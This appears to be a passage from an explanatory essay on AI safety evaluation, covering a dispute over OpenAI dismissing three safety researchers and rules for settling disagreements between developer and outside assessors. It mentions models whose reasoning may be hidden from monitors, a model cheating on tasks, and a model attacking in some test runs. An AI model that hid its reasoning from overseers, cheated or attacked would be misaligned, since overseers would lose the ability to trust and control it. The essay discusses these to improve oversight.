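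OpenAI says an internal investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

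The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she heard it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

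OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The company announced its four embedded assessors in November, as it had promised in its October statement. The three researchers said the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

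The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right to make them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to. He has an interest in the dispute, but their fear would be understandable, since nobody outside the investigation knows what the three did wrong. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. They could list forbidden subjects and approved channels and require the company to give written reasons for any punishment, which would protect trade secrets as well as employees.

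Deciding what to forbid would still be difficult. Developers guard the architecture of their models closely, but the three researchers warned that some new architectures could hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. An evaluator who isn't allowed to ask about architecture could miss that danger. A few evaluators could be allowed to see these details under a security agreement, even if they couldn't publish them.

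### Acting on conflicting results

A fair second team may still disagree with the first, and someone then has to decide what to do with the system. They could adopt the more cautious finding, or call in a third assessor and follow the majority.

The table compares these approaches with treating a system as dangerous only if both assessors judge it dangerous. As in the earlier example, there are 1,000 systems, 200 of them dangerous, and each assessor independently misses 20% of dangerous systems and raises false alarms on 10% of safe ones. The costs are also the same, but both assessors now examine every system.

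| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms | Third assessments | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if both find danger | 72 | 8 | 0 | Less than 7 units |
| Let a third assessor decide | 21 | 22 | 208 | 7 to 85 units |
| Adopt the more cautious finding | 8 | 152 | 0 | More than 85 units |

For systems with high threat potential, adopting the more cautious finding is best. However, this lets one assessor who always finds danger decide every case. False alarms also become more common as the number of assessors grows. With five, at least one would raise a false alarm on 41% of safe systems. It also isn't always clear which finding is more cautious. If a model is good at finding security flaws, withholding it from attackers may also mean withholding it from the people who fix those flaws.

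A third assessor greatly reduces false alarms but increases the number of dangerous systems missed by 13 compared with the cautious rule. The advantage shrinks if the third assessor makes the same mistakes as one of the others. A qualified team may also be unavailable for weeks, and the two sides may argue about whom to appoint. They could agree on a list of names before either sees any results, and draw from it if they need to.

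Averaging doesn't help when both teams err in the same direction. For example, averaging the official estimate of Soviet missile accuracy with an even more alarming one would have made it worse. An average may also be meaningless. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from three ways of scoring its attempts to cheat, average more than 117 hours, but no scoring rule gives that result. People also have a reason to exaggerate if they know someone will average their answers.

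The assessors could instead agree on a test and write down beforehand what each result would mean. For example, OpenAI and AISI could test whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol by running both with their filters on and clearly refusing whenever a model asks for permission to attack. This is probably the best way to settle a factual dispute, but a badly designed test can settle it wrongly. If they agreed on only 20 runs, a model that attacks in 6.3% of runs would have about a 27% chance of never attacking. Some disputes have no suitable test. No measurement available in 1976, for instance, could have shown what Soviet leaders wanted. Even a suitable test may be too slow to help, since a laboratory trial with beginners can take a year.

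Publishing both findings preserves the most information, and the Senate committee wanted estimates to state differences openly, with the evidence and assumptions behind them. But publishing both doesn't settle the disagreement. The official 1969 estimate of Soviet missiles included dissents from several agencies, partly over whether a new missile could carry independently aimed warheads. A National Security Council staff member complained that the text seemed to be a strenuous effort to avoid meaningful conclusions. Publication can also reveal dangerous details, and the press may report only the more dramatic finding.

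### Giving the decision-maker more than a worry

When two competent assessors have evidence for different answers, the decision-maker can choose safeguards that suit the uncertainty, as long as the assessors explain what they disagree about and what would settle it. An intelligence officer objected in 1974 that a devil's advocate would merely leave policymakers to worry, and that is true of dissents without grounds, which aren't worth sending.

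It helps to agree on the steps before anyone has a result to defend. Suppose that a developer finds that a model can't replace an expert in designing a pathogen, and an outside team finds that it can. Rules written in advance could work like this:

1. The developer provisionally adopts the more cautious finding and gives no new customers access to the model.
2. Within 30 days, the two teams run a test they have agreed on, such as the disputed design task with a higher token limit.
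3. If they still disagree, a third assessor reviews the evidence and runs any further tests within another 30 days.
4. A committee of the developer's board then decides, and publishes its reasons along with both original findings, leaving out only details that would help someone make a weapon.

If the outside team had raised a false alarm, this would delay wider access by about two months. That is a small harm compared with a pandemic, but too long a delay for a dispute over a minor fault. In that case, the developer could publish both findings and go ahead. The restrictions should remain until the committee decides, or the developer could get its way just by waiting. The committee should also have a firm deadline, so that an evaluator can't hold up a release indefinitely by asking for more tests.

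A board committee might still side with the company against good evidence. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they intend to follow and report regularly on their progress. They also think that, as embedded assessments mature, particularly serious concerns should go to a government body if the company fails to address them. That body would need its own technical staff, because otherwise it would depend on the two teams whose disagreement it was supposed to settle.
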